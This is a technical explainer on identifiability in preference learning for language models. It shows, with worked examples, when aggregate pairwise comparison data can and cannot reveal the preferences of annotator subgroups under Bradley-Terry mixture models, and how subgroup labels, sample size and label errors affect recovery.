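# When aggregate pairwise preference data identifies the preferences of subgroups

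## What is being identified, and from what data?

Companies that build language models train them partly on human preferences. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and a dataset pools many thousands of these choices from many people. Aggregate pairwise data don't record who made each choice. They give only the share of the mixed population that prefers the first response in each pair. A subgroup is a set of annotators with the same preferences. For example, one subgroup may want blunt advice and another gentle advice. The preferences of subgroups are identified if unlimited aggregate data would be enough to determine them.

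The ICML 2026 paper *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* argues that when subgroups hold conflicting preferences, aggregate pairwise data alone cannot identify both the make-up of the population and the preferences within each subgroup, however large the sample. This is true of some populations but not all. Distinguishing the two cases requires a few definitions, starting with how a comparison becomes a training signal.

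### From comparisons to a reward

The standard model of a single choice dates from Zermelo in 1929 and from Bradley and Terry in 1952, whose names it carries. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a number, its reward, and makes the probability of preferring A to B depend on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any reward gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5 and a gap of 2 gives 0.881, so a person whose reward for A is 2 higher picks A about 88 times in 100. The other 12 choices count as noise in the model.

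Predicted choices depend only on the difference between rewards, so rewards of 7 and 5 predict the same choices as rewards of 2 and 0. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the data therefore fix rewards only up to an added constant, and that analysts usually set one reward to zero or make them all sum to zero. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates another classical condition, for a fixed list of items: a chain of wins must lead from any item to any other. Preference training seldom has such a list, because most prompt-response pairs are unique. A neural network instead generalizes from similar texts, so the population share for a particular pair is usually extrapolated rather than counted.

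That network, the reward model, is typically a language model with one extra output layer. It reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training lowers the average loss over all comparisons, where the loss for each is −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). The loss is 0.13 if the network scores the annotator's choice 2 points above the alternative, and 2.13 if it scores the choice 2 points below. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Lambert (2025) reports in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised in September 2026, that Bradley-Terry models are still used for most preference tuning.

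Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that a language model which maximises a reward under that penalty already encodes the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt x

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model, or policy, gives to response y for prompt x; π_ref is the same probability before preference training; and β sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, so DPO can replace the reward in the loss with the log-ratio and train the policy directly. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of another has an implicit reward gap of 0.14 between them, which corresponds to a 53.5% probability of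 preferring the first.

In both objectives, the reward depends on the prompt and the response but not on the person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, point out that this assumes homogeneous preferences in the target population. Disagreement between annotators then looks like noise around one common reward. If 70% of answers favour A, the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is 0.85, whether every annotator chooses A 70% of the time or 70% of them always choose A and the rest always choose B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the fitted score as the product of an aggregation rule that depends on the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss. It adds that DPO has the same problem because it changes how the reward is represented without accounting for whose preferences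 count. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or signal among the field's open questions.

### A mixture of subgroups

The obvious repair is to give each subgroup its own reward. Suppose there are K subgroups. Subgroup k makes up a share w_k of the annotators, and its members follow a Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards. For an annotator drawn at random,

P(A over B) = Σ_k w_k σ(r_k,A − r_k,B), with the shares w_k adding up to 1

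In the mixture preference model, suppose 60% of annotators have a reward gap of 2 in favour of A and 40% have a gap of 1 in favour of B. The larger subgroup picks A with probability 0.881 and the smaller with probability 0.269, so the population's win rate for A is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.269 = 0.636.

A single Bradley-Terry reward fitted to 0.636 has a gap of 0.56, which matches neither subgroup's gap nor their average of 0.8. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) raises a related problem with standard methods: they assume one preference model although users differ, so it is not clear that they satisfy users even on average.

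The formula assumes, as Chidambaram and colleagues state explicitly, that prompts are assigned to annotators at random, so a person's type has no bearing on which prompts that person sees. If medical prompts went mostly to nurses, the subgroup shares behind the win rates would vary from prompt to prompt. *MiCRo* (2025), which also fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to language-model preferences, lets the shares depend on the prompt, which is more realistic but adds unknowns. In both methods, the number of subgroups, K, is a setting the analyst chooses rather than a known quantity.

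Each subgroup's rewards have their own arbitrary constant. Even if comparisons show that one subgroup prefers A to B by 2 and another prefers B to A by 1, they cannot show which subgroup would be more pleased with A, because adding 10 to all of one subgroup's rewards changes none of its choices.

### Identification comes before estimation

Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the many uses of "identification" in econometrics, distinguishes what an analyst wants to know from everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal. Here the analyst wants to know the shares and the subgroup rewards, and unlimited aggregate pairwise data would reveal the complete table of win rates, free of sampling error. The shares and rewards are identified if, given the model, only one set of values is compatible with that table. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the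 Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, likewise take the win rates as known exactly and ask whether the mixture equations have a single solution.

Estimation is the later step of approximating that solution with finite data. With 200 independent answers, a win rate of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.03; with 20,000, the error falls to about 0.003. But if several ways of dividing the 0.70 between subgroups fit equally well, more answers don't help choose between them, and, as Lewbel notes, no estimator can converge on the true division as the sample grows.

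A quantity is *point identified* if the data leave only one possible value for it, and *partially identified* if they rule out some values but leave more than one. Suppose the population's win rate for A is 0.70 and the analyst knows separately that one subgroup makes up 60% of annotators. That subgroup's own win rate must be between 0.50 and 1, because the other 40% could contribute at most 0.40 of the 0.70 even if all of them chose A. Similarly, the smaller subgroup's rate must be between 0.25 and 1. So the analyst learns that the larger subgroup does not lean against A, but cannot tell which way the smaller one leans. If the analyst doesn't know the subgroups' shares either, the population's win rate puts no bounds on either subgroup's rate.

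*Generic identification* means point identification everywhere except on a set of parameter values of measure zero, which a random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, argued that this is the right standard for many models with hidden classes, and that requiring identification at every parameter value is too demanding. Their main example was a mixture model for sets of yes-or-no variables. Scientists had used it for decades, for example to classify bacteria, although statisticians knew that some of its parameter values were not identified.

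This distinction accounts for much of the apparent conflict in the literature. Zhang and colleagues proved that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry subgroups is generically identified once there are at least five items. *Position* demonstrates that identification fails for two subgroups with opposing preferences, and exact opposites of equal size belong to the exceptional set. Whether that set can be ignored because it has measure zero is a matter of judgement. Ignoring it assumes that preferences are spread smoothly over all possibilities, but people do sort themselves into opposed camps. Populations near the exceptional set are also a problem. Lewbel calls such cases weakly identified, meaning that a unique answer exists in theory, but at realistic sample sizes the estimates are poor and the usual standard errors misstate how poor.

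Under every definition, the numbering of the subgroups remains ambiguous. In the example above, the win rate is 0.636 whether the 60% subgroup is called number 1 or number 2. K latent subgroups can be numbered in K! ways, which is 2 for two subgroups and 24 for four. Statisticians call this label switching. It is harmless for identification, and Allman and colleagues follow the usual practice of counting a model as identified if renumbering is the only freedom left. It can still cause problems in a Bayesian analysis that averages across numberings, because the averaging blurs the subgroups together. An analyst also needs information besides the number to say that a fitted "subgroup 1" consists of older annotators, or of people who like blunt advice.

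### Four kinds of record

What we could learn from unlimited data depends on which columns the dataset has. In each of the four invented rows below, an annotator read the prompt "Is it rude to skip my cousin's wedding?" and preferred a blunt response to a gentle one.

| Kind of record | Prompt | Preferred | Rejected | Recorded about the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous comparison | Cousin's wedding | Blunt | Gentle | Nothing |
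| Comparison with a subgroup label | Cousin's wedding | Blunt | Gentle | Subgroup: wants direct advice |
| Comparison with covariates | Cousin's wedding | Blunt | Gentle | Age 34; Kenya; university degree; employed |
| Comparison linked by annotator ID | Cousin's wedding | Blunt | Gentle | Annotator 0417 |

Rafailov and colleagues assume anonymous comparisons. Their dataset is a list of triples (prompt, preferred response, rejected response), and the loss uses only these. Averaged over many annotators, these triples give only the aggregate win rates.

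A subgroup label records which subgroup an annotator belongs to. A covariate is a recorded feature that may help predict membership but doesn't determine it. The same column can be either, depending on the question. Country is a label if the question is what Kenyan annotators prefer on average, but a covariate if the subgroups are the blunt-advice and gentle-advice camps, since country at most shifts the odds of belonging to one camp. PRISM, a preference dataset built to capture diverse values, records such features. *MixDPO* (2026) uses PRISM's fields for age, gender, education and employment status to check whether a trained model serves some groups worse than the aggregate score suggests.

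An annotator ID is useful only when it appears in more than one row, because an analyst can then count how often people who prefer the blunt response in one comparison also prefer it in another. Chidambaram and colleagues' method uses data of this kind, which record the annotator along with the prompt and the two responses. Zhang and colleagues stress that such data are much more informative than anonymous pairs, in which any two comparisons may come from different types of user. A full ranking of several responses has the same advantage, because all the pairwise preferences it contains come from one person.

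Real datasets can combine these columns, and deleting them makes a record anonymous. The deleted columns can't be recovered from the anonymous record, so what is recorded at collection limits every later analysis.

### Three routes to the subgroups

With subgroup labels, an analyst can compute each subgroup's win rates directly. With covariates such as age, the analyst can compare populations that contain the latent subgroups in different proportions, such as younger and older annotators, and infer each subgroup's preferences from how the win rates differ. This also requires an exclusion restriction, the assumption that age changes which subgroup a person is likely to be in but not what that subgroup prefers. With only anonymous comparisons, the analyst must restrict the mixture, for example by assuming that there are exactly two subgroups and that each follows the Bradley-Terry model. These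 assumptions rule out other populations that would produce the same win rates. This third approach needs no information about the annotators, so analysts can apply it to existing datasets. However, if the assumptions are false, the equations may still have a single solution, and that solution will be wrong.

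## Why can different subgroups produce the same aggregate data?

A win rate is an average over subgroups, and very different subgroups can have the same average. A dataset covers many pairs of responses, though, and if each person's choices follow some pattern, combining the pairs may resolve some of this ambiguity. How much it resolves depends on the pattern the analyst assumes. The ambiguity is greatest if a person's preferences on different pairs can be unrelated. It remains if everyone has a consistent ranking, and part of it remains even if rewards follow a simple formula.

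### One pair of responses

Suppose annotators split evenly between the blunt and the gentle answer about the cousin's wedding. Every annotator might be torn, and as likely to favour one answer as the other. Half of them might always want the blunt answer and the other half always the gentle one. Or nobody may have a preference, and people click at random because the form requires a choice. The win rate is 50% in all three cases, but a developer would want to average out the disagreement if people are torn, personalise the answers if they are divided, and ask a better question if they have no preference.

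Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly how much anonymous answers leave open. They describe the population's view of a pair with three quantities:

- μ, the aggregate directional preference, is the share of answers for A minus the share for B. A win rate of 0.70 means that μ is 0.40.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, measures stable differences between people. Each annotator has an average answer between +1 (always A) and −1 (always B), and τ is the variance of these averages across annotators.
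- α, the non-binary mass, is the share of answers that would have been a tie, a refusal or an abstention if the form had allowed one.

Their theorem states that anonymous binary answers determine μ but not the other two. Given μ, the data are compatible with every non-negative α and τ that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

and with no others. For an even split, μ is 0 and the conditions reduce to α + τ ≤ 1. This region is a triangle, and the three populations above are its corners: α and τ are both 0 if everyone is torn, τ is 1 if two fixed camps oppose each other, and α is 1 if nobody has a preference.

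At a win rate of 0.70, α can be anything from 0 to 0.6, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84 − α. If every annotator picks A 70% of the time, both are 0. If 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B, τ is 0.84. If 40% always pick A and the other 60% would rather not choose, α is 0.6 and τ is 0.24. In this last case, B receives 30% of the choices although nobody prefers it. The range of possible values narrows as agreement grows. At a win rate of 0.95, α is at most 0.1 and τ at most 0.19, and a unanimous result leaves no ambiguity. Anonymous answers are therefore least informative about the source of disagreement on the most contested pairs, where a developer most needs to know it.

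The proof starts from the fact that a person who would decline to choose a fraction a of the time has an average answer m between −(1 − a) and 1 − a. Averaging |m| ≤ 1 − a over the population gives the limit on α. Since m² is never larger than |m|, m² is also at most 1 − a, and averaging this inequality gives the limit on τ. Saravanan and colleagues show that every point inside the limits is possible by constructing populations. Identical annotators give τ = 0. A population in which each person always picks A, always picks B or always declines gives the largest possible τ, and blending the two populations gives every value in between.

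Adding more pairs doesn't help identify subgroup preferences in this model. The proof takes any population and replaces people's attitudes to one pair with a different set of attitudes that has the same μ. Their attitudes to all other pairs stay the same, so no win rate changes. This works because the model doesn't restrict how one person's preferences on different pairs are related.

The theorem also makes the generous assumption that people with no preference are equally likely to choose either option. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer A, 30% prefer B, and the remaining 40% have no preference but pick A three times out of four, perhaps because A is longer. A's win rate is then 0.60, although as many people prefer B as prefer A. An analyst who doesn't know about this habit can't be sure even of the direction of the average preference.

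If two populations have the same μ on every pair, any test that tries to tell them apart using only anonymous binary answers will be wrong at least half the time on one of them. Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of pair that had the same set of μ values but called for different actions: averaging out noise, personalising, or asking again. With 512 anonymous answers per pair, a rule that used only those answers chose the right action about as often as random guessing would. To distinguish such cases, they propose repeating questions to the same annotator and letting annotators abstain.

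The theorem is limited in what it can reveal about subgroups. A large τ would show that stable differences between annotators exist, but not that they are differences in values, nor which annotators belong in the same subgroup. Two annotators who consistently interpret the instructions differently contribute to persistent disagreement, just as two annotators with different values do.

### Consistent rankings

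Much of this freedom comes from letting people be noisy, undecided or inconsistent. Suppose instead that every annotator has a fixed ranking of all the responses and always answers according to it. Then the only unknown is how many people hold each ranking.

Pair rates can fail to identify the subgroups' rankings even with only three responses. Let abc mean the ranking that puts a first, b second and c last. If half the population holds abc and the other half holds its reverse, cba, each response beats each other response 50% of the time. If half instead holds acb and the other half holds its reverse, bca, the rates are again all 50%, even though the two populations have no ranking in common.

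An even split on every pair might look like a special coincidence, but the same exchange works in lopsided populations. Any group that holds abc and cba in equal numbers can make way for an equally large group that holds acb and bca in equal numbers, whatever the rest of the population prefers. Here 80% of the population changes its ranking in this way:

| Population | a beats b | b beats c | a beats c | First choices |
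|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% abc, 40% cba | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% a, 40% c |
| 20% abc, 40% acb, 40% bca | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% a, 40% b |

A developer that can offer users two of the three responses should offer a and c to the first population, but a and b to the second. The developer cannot tell from the pair rates which population it has, or even whether there are two subgroups or three.

As the number of responses grows, the number of unknowns grows much faster than the amount of aggregate data. Ten responses form 45 pairs, so the data supply 45 numbers. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, whose shares must add up to 1, which leaves 3,628,799 unknowns. Each pair rate is a sum of ranking shares, so the data give 45 linear equations. If every ranking has a positive share, infinitely many populations satisfy these equations.

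Some alignment methods choose one of the possible populations that fit the data. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), which infers a population's distribution of preferences from pairwise data without any information about groups, calls the recovery of a distribution over reward functions "inherently ill-conditioned". Its method selects a distribution with a particular structure so that the trained policy can satisfy proportionality and robustness requirements. This is a defensible way to make a decision when several populations are possible. However, the selected distribution isn't an estimate of what the real subgroups prefer, because the requirements, not the data, determine which distribution is selected.

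### Rewards built from features

Reward models generalize between similar texts. This suggests the stronger assumption that every annotator's reward is a weighted sum of the same features, such as relevance, informativeness and style, and that only the weights differ between people. Chidambaram and colleagues use this assumption to analyze identification. If v is the list of feature differences between responses A and B, and b is a person's list of weights, the reward difference is b·v, the sum of the feature differences, each multiplied by its weight. That person picks A with probability σ(b·v).

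All of a person's choices now follow from a few numbers, so the pairs constrain each other tightly. Even so, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one anonymous binary choice per person does not identify the distribution of weights. Let half the population have weights β and half have the exact opposite, −β. The logistic function satisfies σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d), so the win rate on any pair is

0.5 σ(β·v) + 0.5 σ(−β·v) = 0.5

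If two equally sized subgroups have opposite preferences, β and −β, the win rate is 50% on every pair, whatever β is. The aggregate data therefore can't identify β, even if we ignore which subgroup is numbered first. One population may be strongly divided over style and another mildly divided over relevance, but both produce the same win rates, as does a population that doesn't care about any of the features.

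This lemma concerns opposed subgroups of equal size, but the reason behind it applies to every population. Subtract one half from the logistic function and call the result h, so that h(d) = σ(d) − 1/2. This function is *odd*, meaning that h(−d) = −h(d): a person with opposite weights departs from 50% by the same amount in the other direction. Let f(b) be the density of people with weights b. For a pair with feature differences v, the win rate P(v) satisfies

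P(v) − 1/2 = ∫ h(b·v) f(b) db = ½ ∫ h(b·v) [f(b) − f(−b)] db

The second equality pairs each b with −b, whose contribution has the opposite sign. With a few separate subgroups instead of a smooth density, sums replace the integrals. In either case, f affects the win rates only through f(b) − f(−b), the number of people with given weights minus the number with the opposite weights. Aggregate data can therefore identify at most the net support for each set of weights, not the total number of people on both sides.

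Suppose the only feature that varies is bluntness, and consider a pair in which the reward difference is 2 for people who want bluntness and −2 for people who want gentleness. These populations all have net support of 40% for bluntness:

| Want bluntness | Want gentleness | Don't care about tone | Blunt response's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.652 |
| 55% | 15% | 30% | 0.652 |
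| 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.652 |

The win rate in the top row is 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119, and in the bottom row it is 0.4 × 0.881 + 0.6 × 0.5. Using pairs with a larger or smaller contrast in tone doesn't distinguish the rows, because all three win rates are 0.592 at a reward difference of 1 and 0.693 at a difference of 4. Assuming exactly two subgroups wouldn't help either, since both the top and bottom rows have two. Yet a model trained to be blunt would displease 30% of the people in the top row and nobody in the bottom row.

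The missing 60% may care about something other than tone. If responses also vary in formality, 30% of annotators could want formal answers and 30% informal ones, with none of them caring about tone, and every win rate would stay the same. In general, adding or removing opposed groups of equal size, or replacing them with other such groups, leaves the win rates unchanged as long as the shares still add up to 100%.

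Net support still limits the possible sizes of subgroups. The group with given weights must be at least as large as its surplus over its opponents, so every row of the table must have at least 40% who want bluntness and at most 30% who want gentleness. If the pairs are varied enough to determine net support for every set of weights, they set a minimum size for each subgroup. The remaining uncertainty depends on how many people these minimums leave unaccounted for, which is 60% here.

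Economists encountered the same obstacle in models of yes-or-no choices. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) assumes that each person puts their own weights on an option's characteristics and says yes when the weighted sum is at least zero. Only the direction of the weights matters, because doubling them all changes no answers. The share of people who say yes to an option is therefore the share whose weights point into one half of the space of directions. The paper splits the distribution of weights, f(b), into an odd part, (f(b) − f(−b))/2, and an even part, (f(b) + f(−b))/2. It shows that the even part contributes the same constant to every choice probability, so no amount of data recovers it.

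Their model contains no logistic function, so a different curve for converting rewards into choices would not fix the problem, which arises because people with opposite weights make opposite choices. They also show that recovering even the odd part requires characteristics that vary over their whole possible range, which excludes features with only a few values. To recover the rest, they assume that everyone's weights lie in the same half of the space, for example because nobody likes higher prices. Opposed subgroups violate that assumption by definition.

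Chidambaram and colleagues tested the effect on simulated annotators, each with one of three personalities defined by weights on five traits. Two of the personalities had exactly opposite weights, and each made up 30% of the annotators. The third made up the other 40%. Every annotator made only one comparison. By the derivation above, the two opposed personalities cancel out, so the win rates are the same as if 60% of the annotators had answered at random.

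The results followed this pattern. Their clustering method fits several policies, and they scored the best one for each personality. With binary choices, its accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% for the two opposed personalities, but 65.1% for the third, which has no opponent. A single DPO policy trained on everyone's answers did about as well, at 53.2%, 51.2% and 66.6%. Policies trained with the true personality labels reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%, but they used a large labelled dataset, so some of their advantage may come from having more data. The difference between the third personality and the other two within the clustering method's own results is more telling.

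### Hidden error in single-reward models

The ICML position paper states its claim about conflicting subgroups in Bayesian terms, as a failure to identify the posterior. A posterior is the set of probabilities an analyst assigns after combining prior beliefs with the data. If each possible dataset has the same probability under the population in the table's top row as under the one in the bottom row, no dataset can change the relative probabilities of the two populations. An analyst who starts out thinking the 70/30 split is three times as likely as the 40/60 split will still think so after a million comparisons. The posterior may look precise, but the relative probabilities it assigns to these two populations come entirely from the prior.

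*Position* supports its argument with two simulations of a Bradley-Terry population in which two subgroups have opposing preferences over five attributes. In the first, the subgroups conflicted strongly, and a single reward model fitted to the pooled answers had weights close to zero on every attribute. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the aggregate preferences but 0.06 to 0.07 for preferences within the subgroups, about eight times as much. In the second, the ratio of within-subgroup error to aggregate error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the diversity of the subgroups increased from 0 to 3.

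The weights collapse for the reason given in the lemma. If two subgroups of similar size want opposite things, most win rates are close to 50%, and a reward model with zero weights predicts 50% for every pair. Its predictions are nearly right for the population, so a developer who looked only at the aggregate error would not notice that they are wrong for almost everyone in it. If the reported errors are squared errors in choice probabilities, as their size suggests, an error of 0.0625 corresponds to predicting 50% for a person who chooses A 75% of the time.

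But these simulations measure the failure of a model with one reward, which would get the subgroups wrong even if the data identified them perfectly. Suppose everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1, but half give bluntness a weight of 2 and the other half give it −2. When two responses differ only by one unit of bluntness, the blunter one wins 50% of the time overall. The best single reward therefore gives bluntness no weight, and its predictions for these pairs are off by 38 percentage points for each subgroup. The model in *Position*'s simulation fails in a similar way.

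Here, however, the conflict affects the aggregate data. A response that is one unit more accurate, with no difference in tone, wins 73.1% of the time. If the same response is also one unit blunter, it wins 95.3% of the time in one subgroup and 26.9% in the other, for an average of 61.1%. If nobody cared about tone, the average would still be 73.1%. Because both subgroups value accuracy, their weights are not exact opposites and do not cancel. Each subgroup has a floor of 50%, so the two floors account for the whole population. With sufficiently varied pairs, the win rates would therefore identify both subgroups, provided that rewards are weighted sums of the features and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

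*Position*'s general claim is thus too broad for the model that it simulates. In a Bradley-Terry mixture with two subgroups, conflict prevents identification only if it extends to everything that either subgroup cares about. A proof that a two-subgroup model cannot be recovered would have to give two different sets of shares and weights that produce the same win rates, as Chidambaram and colleagues' lemma does for opposed subgroups of equal size. A large error in a one-reward model does not prove this. The claim is better supported if the analyst makes no assumptions about how preferences on different pairs are related, since Saravanan and colleagues' theorem then applies to every contested pair.

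The simulations are still a useful warning that aggregate metrics can mask differences between subgroups in evaluation, whether or not the data identifies the subgroups' preferences. *MixDPO* also found this masking, but traced it to the disproportionate weight these metrics give to frequent kinds of comparison. That can happen even if a dataset records every annotator's subgroup. *Position* responds to the masking by proposing a disclosure standard for papers on pluralistic alignment.

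Two subgroups seldom disagree about everything, so their preferences should rarely cancel exactly, but when they nearly cancel, the aggregate data identifies them only weakly. In the example of accuracy and bluntness, the evidence of conflict was a drop in the win rate from 73.1% to 61.1%, and about 70 answers to that kind of pair would make the drop twice as large as its standard error. If the annotators cared much less about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, but felt as strongly as before about tone, the win rate would drop only from 52.5% to 51.1%, and the same level of confidence would take nearly 4,800 answers. The model would also have to be correct to within about a percentage point, since a slight preference for whichever response appears first could produce a shift of the same size.

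## What do subgroup labels identify?

If every comparison carries a correct subgroup label, an analyst can sort the comparisons by label and compute each subgroup's win rate on each pair. With unlimited answers, these rates are exact. The analyst needs no model of how people choose. Even subgroups with exactly opposite preferences are easy to tell apart, although their preferences cancel out in anonymous data.

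*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses. Half of the population gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Without labels, every win rate is 50%, so a developer has no reason to favour any response and may pick A or C because of sampling noise, even though each is the worst option for half the population. With labels, the developer can see that one half prefers A to B 62% of the time and A to C 73% of the time, while the other half has the reverse preferences, and can therefore identify B as a compromise.

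### From win rates to rewards

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a subgroup's win rate p for A over B gives the gap between its rewards directly:

r_A − r_B = log [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose a subgroup prefers A to B 73.1% of the time and B to C 88.1% of the time. In log-odds, the gaps are 1 and 2, so A is 3 above C. The model therefore predicts that the subgroup would choose A over C 95.3% of the time, even if nobody in it ever compared the two.

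This works only if the subgroup's own comparisons connect all the responses, meaning that a chain of compared pairs links any response to any other. The reward difference between two responses is then the sum of the differences along the chain. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but nine well-chosen pairs are enough to connect them. If the subgroup has compared only A with B and C with D, more comparisons of those two pairs will not show whether it prefers A to C. Comparisons by other subgroups cannot supply the missing information. If younger annotators compared A with B and older annotators compared B with C, the pooled comparisons connect all three responses, but neither subgroup's own comparisons do. Finite samples need the stronger condition from the first section, a chain of wins from any response to any other, because the best-fitting reward for a response that never loses is infinite.

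If rewards are weighted sums of features, each feature must differ within some of the pairs a subgroup compares, and the differences must occur in enough combinations to separate the features' effects. Zhong and colleagues express this by requiring all eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the feature differences to be positive. If a subgroup only sees pairs whose two responses are equally formal, the analyst can't identify its weight on formality.

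Labels don't determine the arbitrary constant in each subgroup's rewards, though. In the example with three responses, B is the compromise only because both halves' rewards run from 0 to 1. If the first half's rewards were all 10 higher, a rule that maximises the reward of the worse-off half would pick C, since the second half would have the lower reward under every response and C is its favourite. Zhong and colleagues fix the constant by assumption and acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy.

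### Averages within a labelled group

A labelled group's win rate is still an average over its members. If 60% of Kenyan annotators choose the blunt response about the cousin's wedding, the country label doesn't show whether they all lean slightly towards bluntness or are split into two camps. Saravanan and colleagues' theorem applies within the group too.

The choice of subgroups therefore has to match the question. A country label is enough to set the default tone of a product for Kenyan users, but not to find out how many Kenyans would be upset by blunt advice.

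Hidden camps within a labelled group can also distort the rewards inferred from its win rates, because a mixture of Bradley-Terry subgroups doesn't generally follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the group has reward gaps of 3 between A and B and 3 between B and C, while the other half is indifferent among all three. The group then prefers A to B 72.6% of the time, and B to C at the same rate. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to these two rates infers a gap of 0.98 for each pair and predicts that A beats C 87.6% of the time, but the actual rate is 74.9%. Collecting some comparisons of A with C would expose the error, so it helps to gather data on more pairs than the minimum needed to connect the items.

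Data from real annotators suggest that people in the same demographic group often disagree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, AAAI-26) reports 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, whose gender, age, ethnicity and politics were recorded. Each person rated five model responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Agreement on toxicity was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White and 0.44 among Black participants, and 0.38 among both men and women. These low values show that knowing someone's group leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained, but they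 don't prove that the groups contain distinct camps, since careless or noisy ratings would also reduce agreement.

### Coverage and sample size

To compare subgroups, an analyst needs each subgroup's answers to the same pairs. If nurses chose longer responses more often than other annotators but saw mostly medical prompts, the difference may come from the prompts.

Ali and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing every participant's items at random from one pool of 1,761 prompt-response pairs. But each item had only 3.1 raters on average. The 138 Black participants supplied 690 ratings of each quality, so at least 1,071 items had no Black rater. Such data can show how subgroups differ on average over the pool, but rarely how they differ on a particular response.

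Estimating a subgroup's win rate on a single pair takes many more answers than that. With n independent answers, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 0.5. For a margin of 0.05 in that worst case,

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

If the subgroup makes up 5% of annotators and the developer recruits at random, the developer must recruit about 385 / 0.05 = 7,700 annotators to expect 385 answers from the subgroup on one pair. The number of subgroup members in a random sample varies, so a sample of 7,700 would fall short about half the time. Recruiting about 8,400 would give a 95% chance of reaching 385.

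Stratified recruitment, which sets a quota for each subgroup, is much cheaper. With 385 answers from the small subgroup and 385 from everyone else, 770 answers give both rates to within 0.05. Without membership records, finding the 385 members means screening about 7,700 people, but a screening question costs less than an annotation. Because the small subgroup supplies half the answers, the developer must weight the two rates by 0.05 and 0.95 to recover the population's win rate. A single reward model trained on the unweighted answers would give the small subgroup's preferences too much weight.

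Estimating the difference between two subgroups to within 0.05 requires about 770 answers from each, since both rates contribute sampling error. These figures are per pair, so estimating each subgroup's own rates on 1,000 pairs would take 385,000 answers from that subgroup. Models that use features to share information between pairs need far fewer answers, but their estimates depend on having the right features.

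### Wrong labels

Labels can be wrong because people misreport, because a form offers the wrong categories, or because a company guesses them. Suppose a company guesses from account activity whether its annotators are younger or older, and 20% of the people in each recorded group actually belong to the other. Younger annotators choose the blunt response 80% of the time and older annotators 20% of the time. The recorded rates are

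recorded younger: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

recorded older: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

The errors mix the groups and shrink the difference between them from 0.60 to 0.36. The four numbers 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 form an error matrix, whose rows give the true composition of each recorded group. An analyst who knows the matrix can invert it:

younger = (0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 0.32) / 0.6 = 0.80

older = (0.8 × 0.32 − 0.2 × 0.68) / 0.6 = 0.20

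The divisor, 0.6, is the determinant of the matrix (0.8² − 0.2²). Dividing by it magnifies the estimated difference between the subgroups and its sampling error alike. The variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 1/0.6², so the analyst needs about 2.8 times as many answers to estimate the corrected difference as precisely as the recorded one. For each subgroup's own rate, the factor is about 1.9 if the recorded groups have similar sizes and variances. Both factors rise steeply as label errors become more common. With 40% errors, the factor for the difference is 25. With 50% errors, the two recorded rates are equal and the matrix has no inverse, so the subgroups' own rates can't be recovered.

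All of this requires knowing the entries of the matrix. The recorded rates of 0.68 and 0.32 are compatible with any symmetric error rate from 0 to 32%. If the error rate is 0, the recorded rates are the true ones. If it is 32%, every younger annotator chooses the blunt response and no older annotator does. An analyst who wrongly assumes a 10% error rate would report 0.725 and 0.275. Without the error rate, the subgroup rates are therefore only partially identified, although the direction of the difference is clear as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. One remedy is to estimate the matrix from a random subsample whose true labels have been established, for instance by asking its members for their age.

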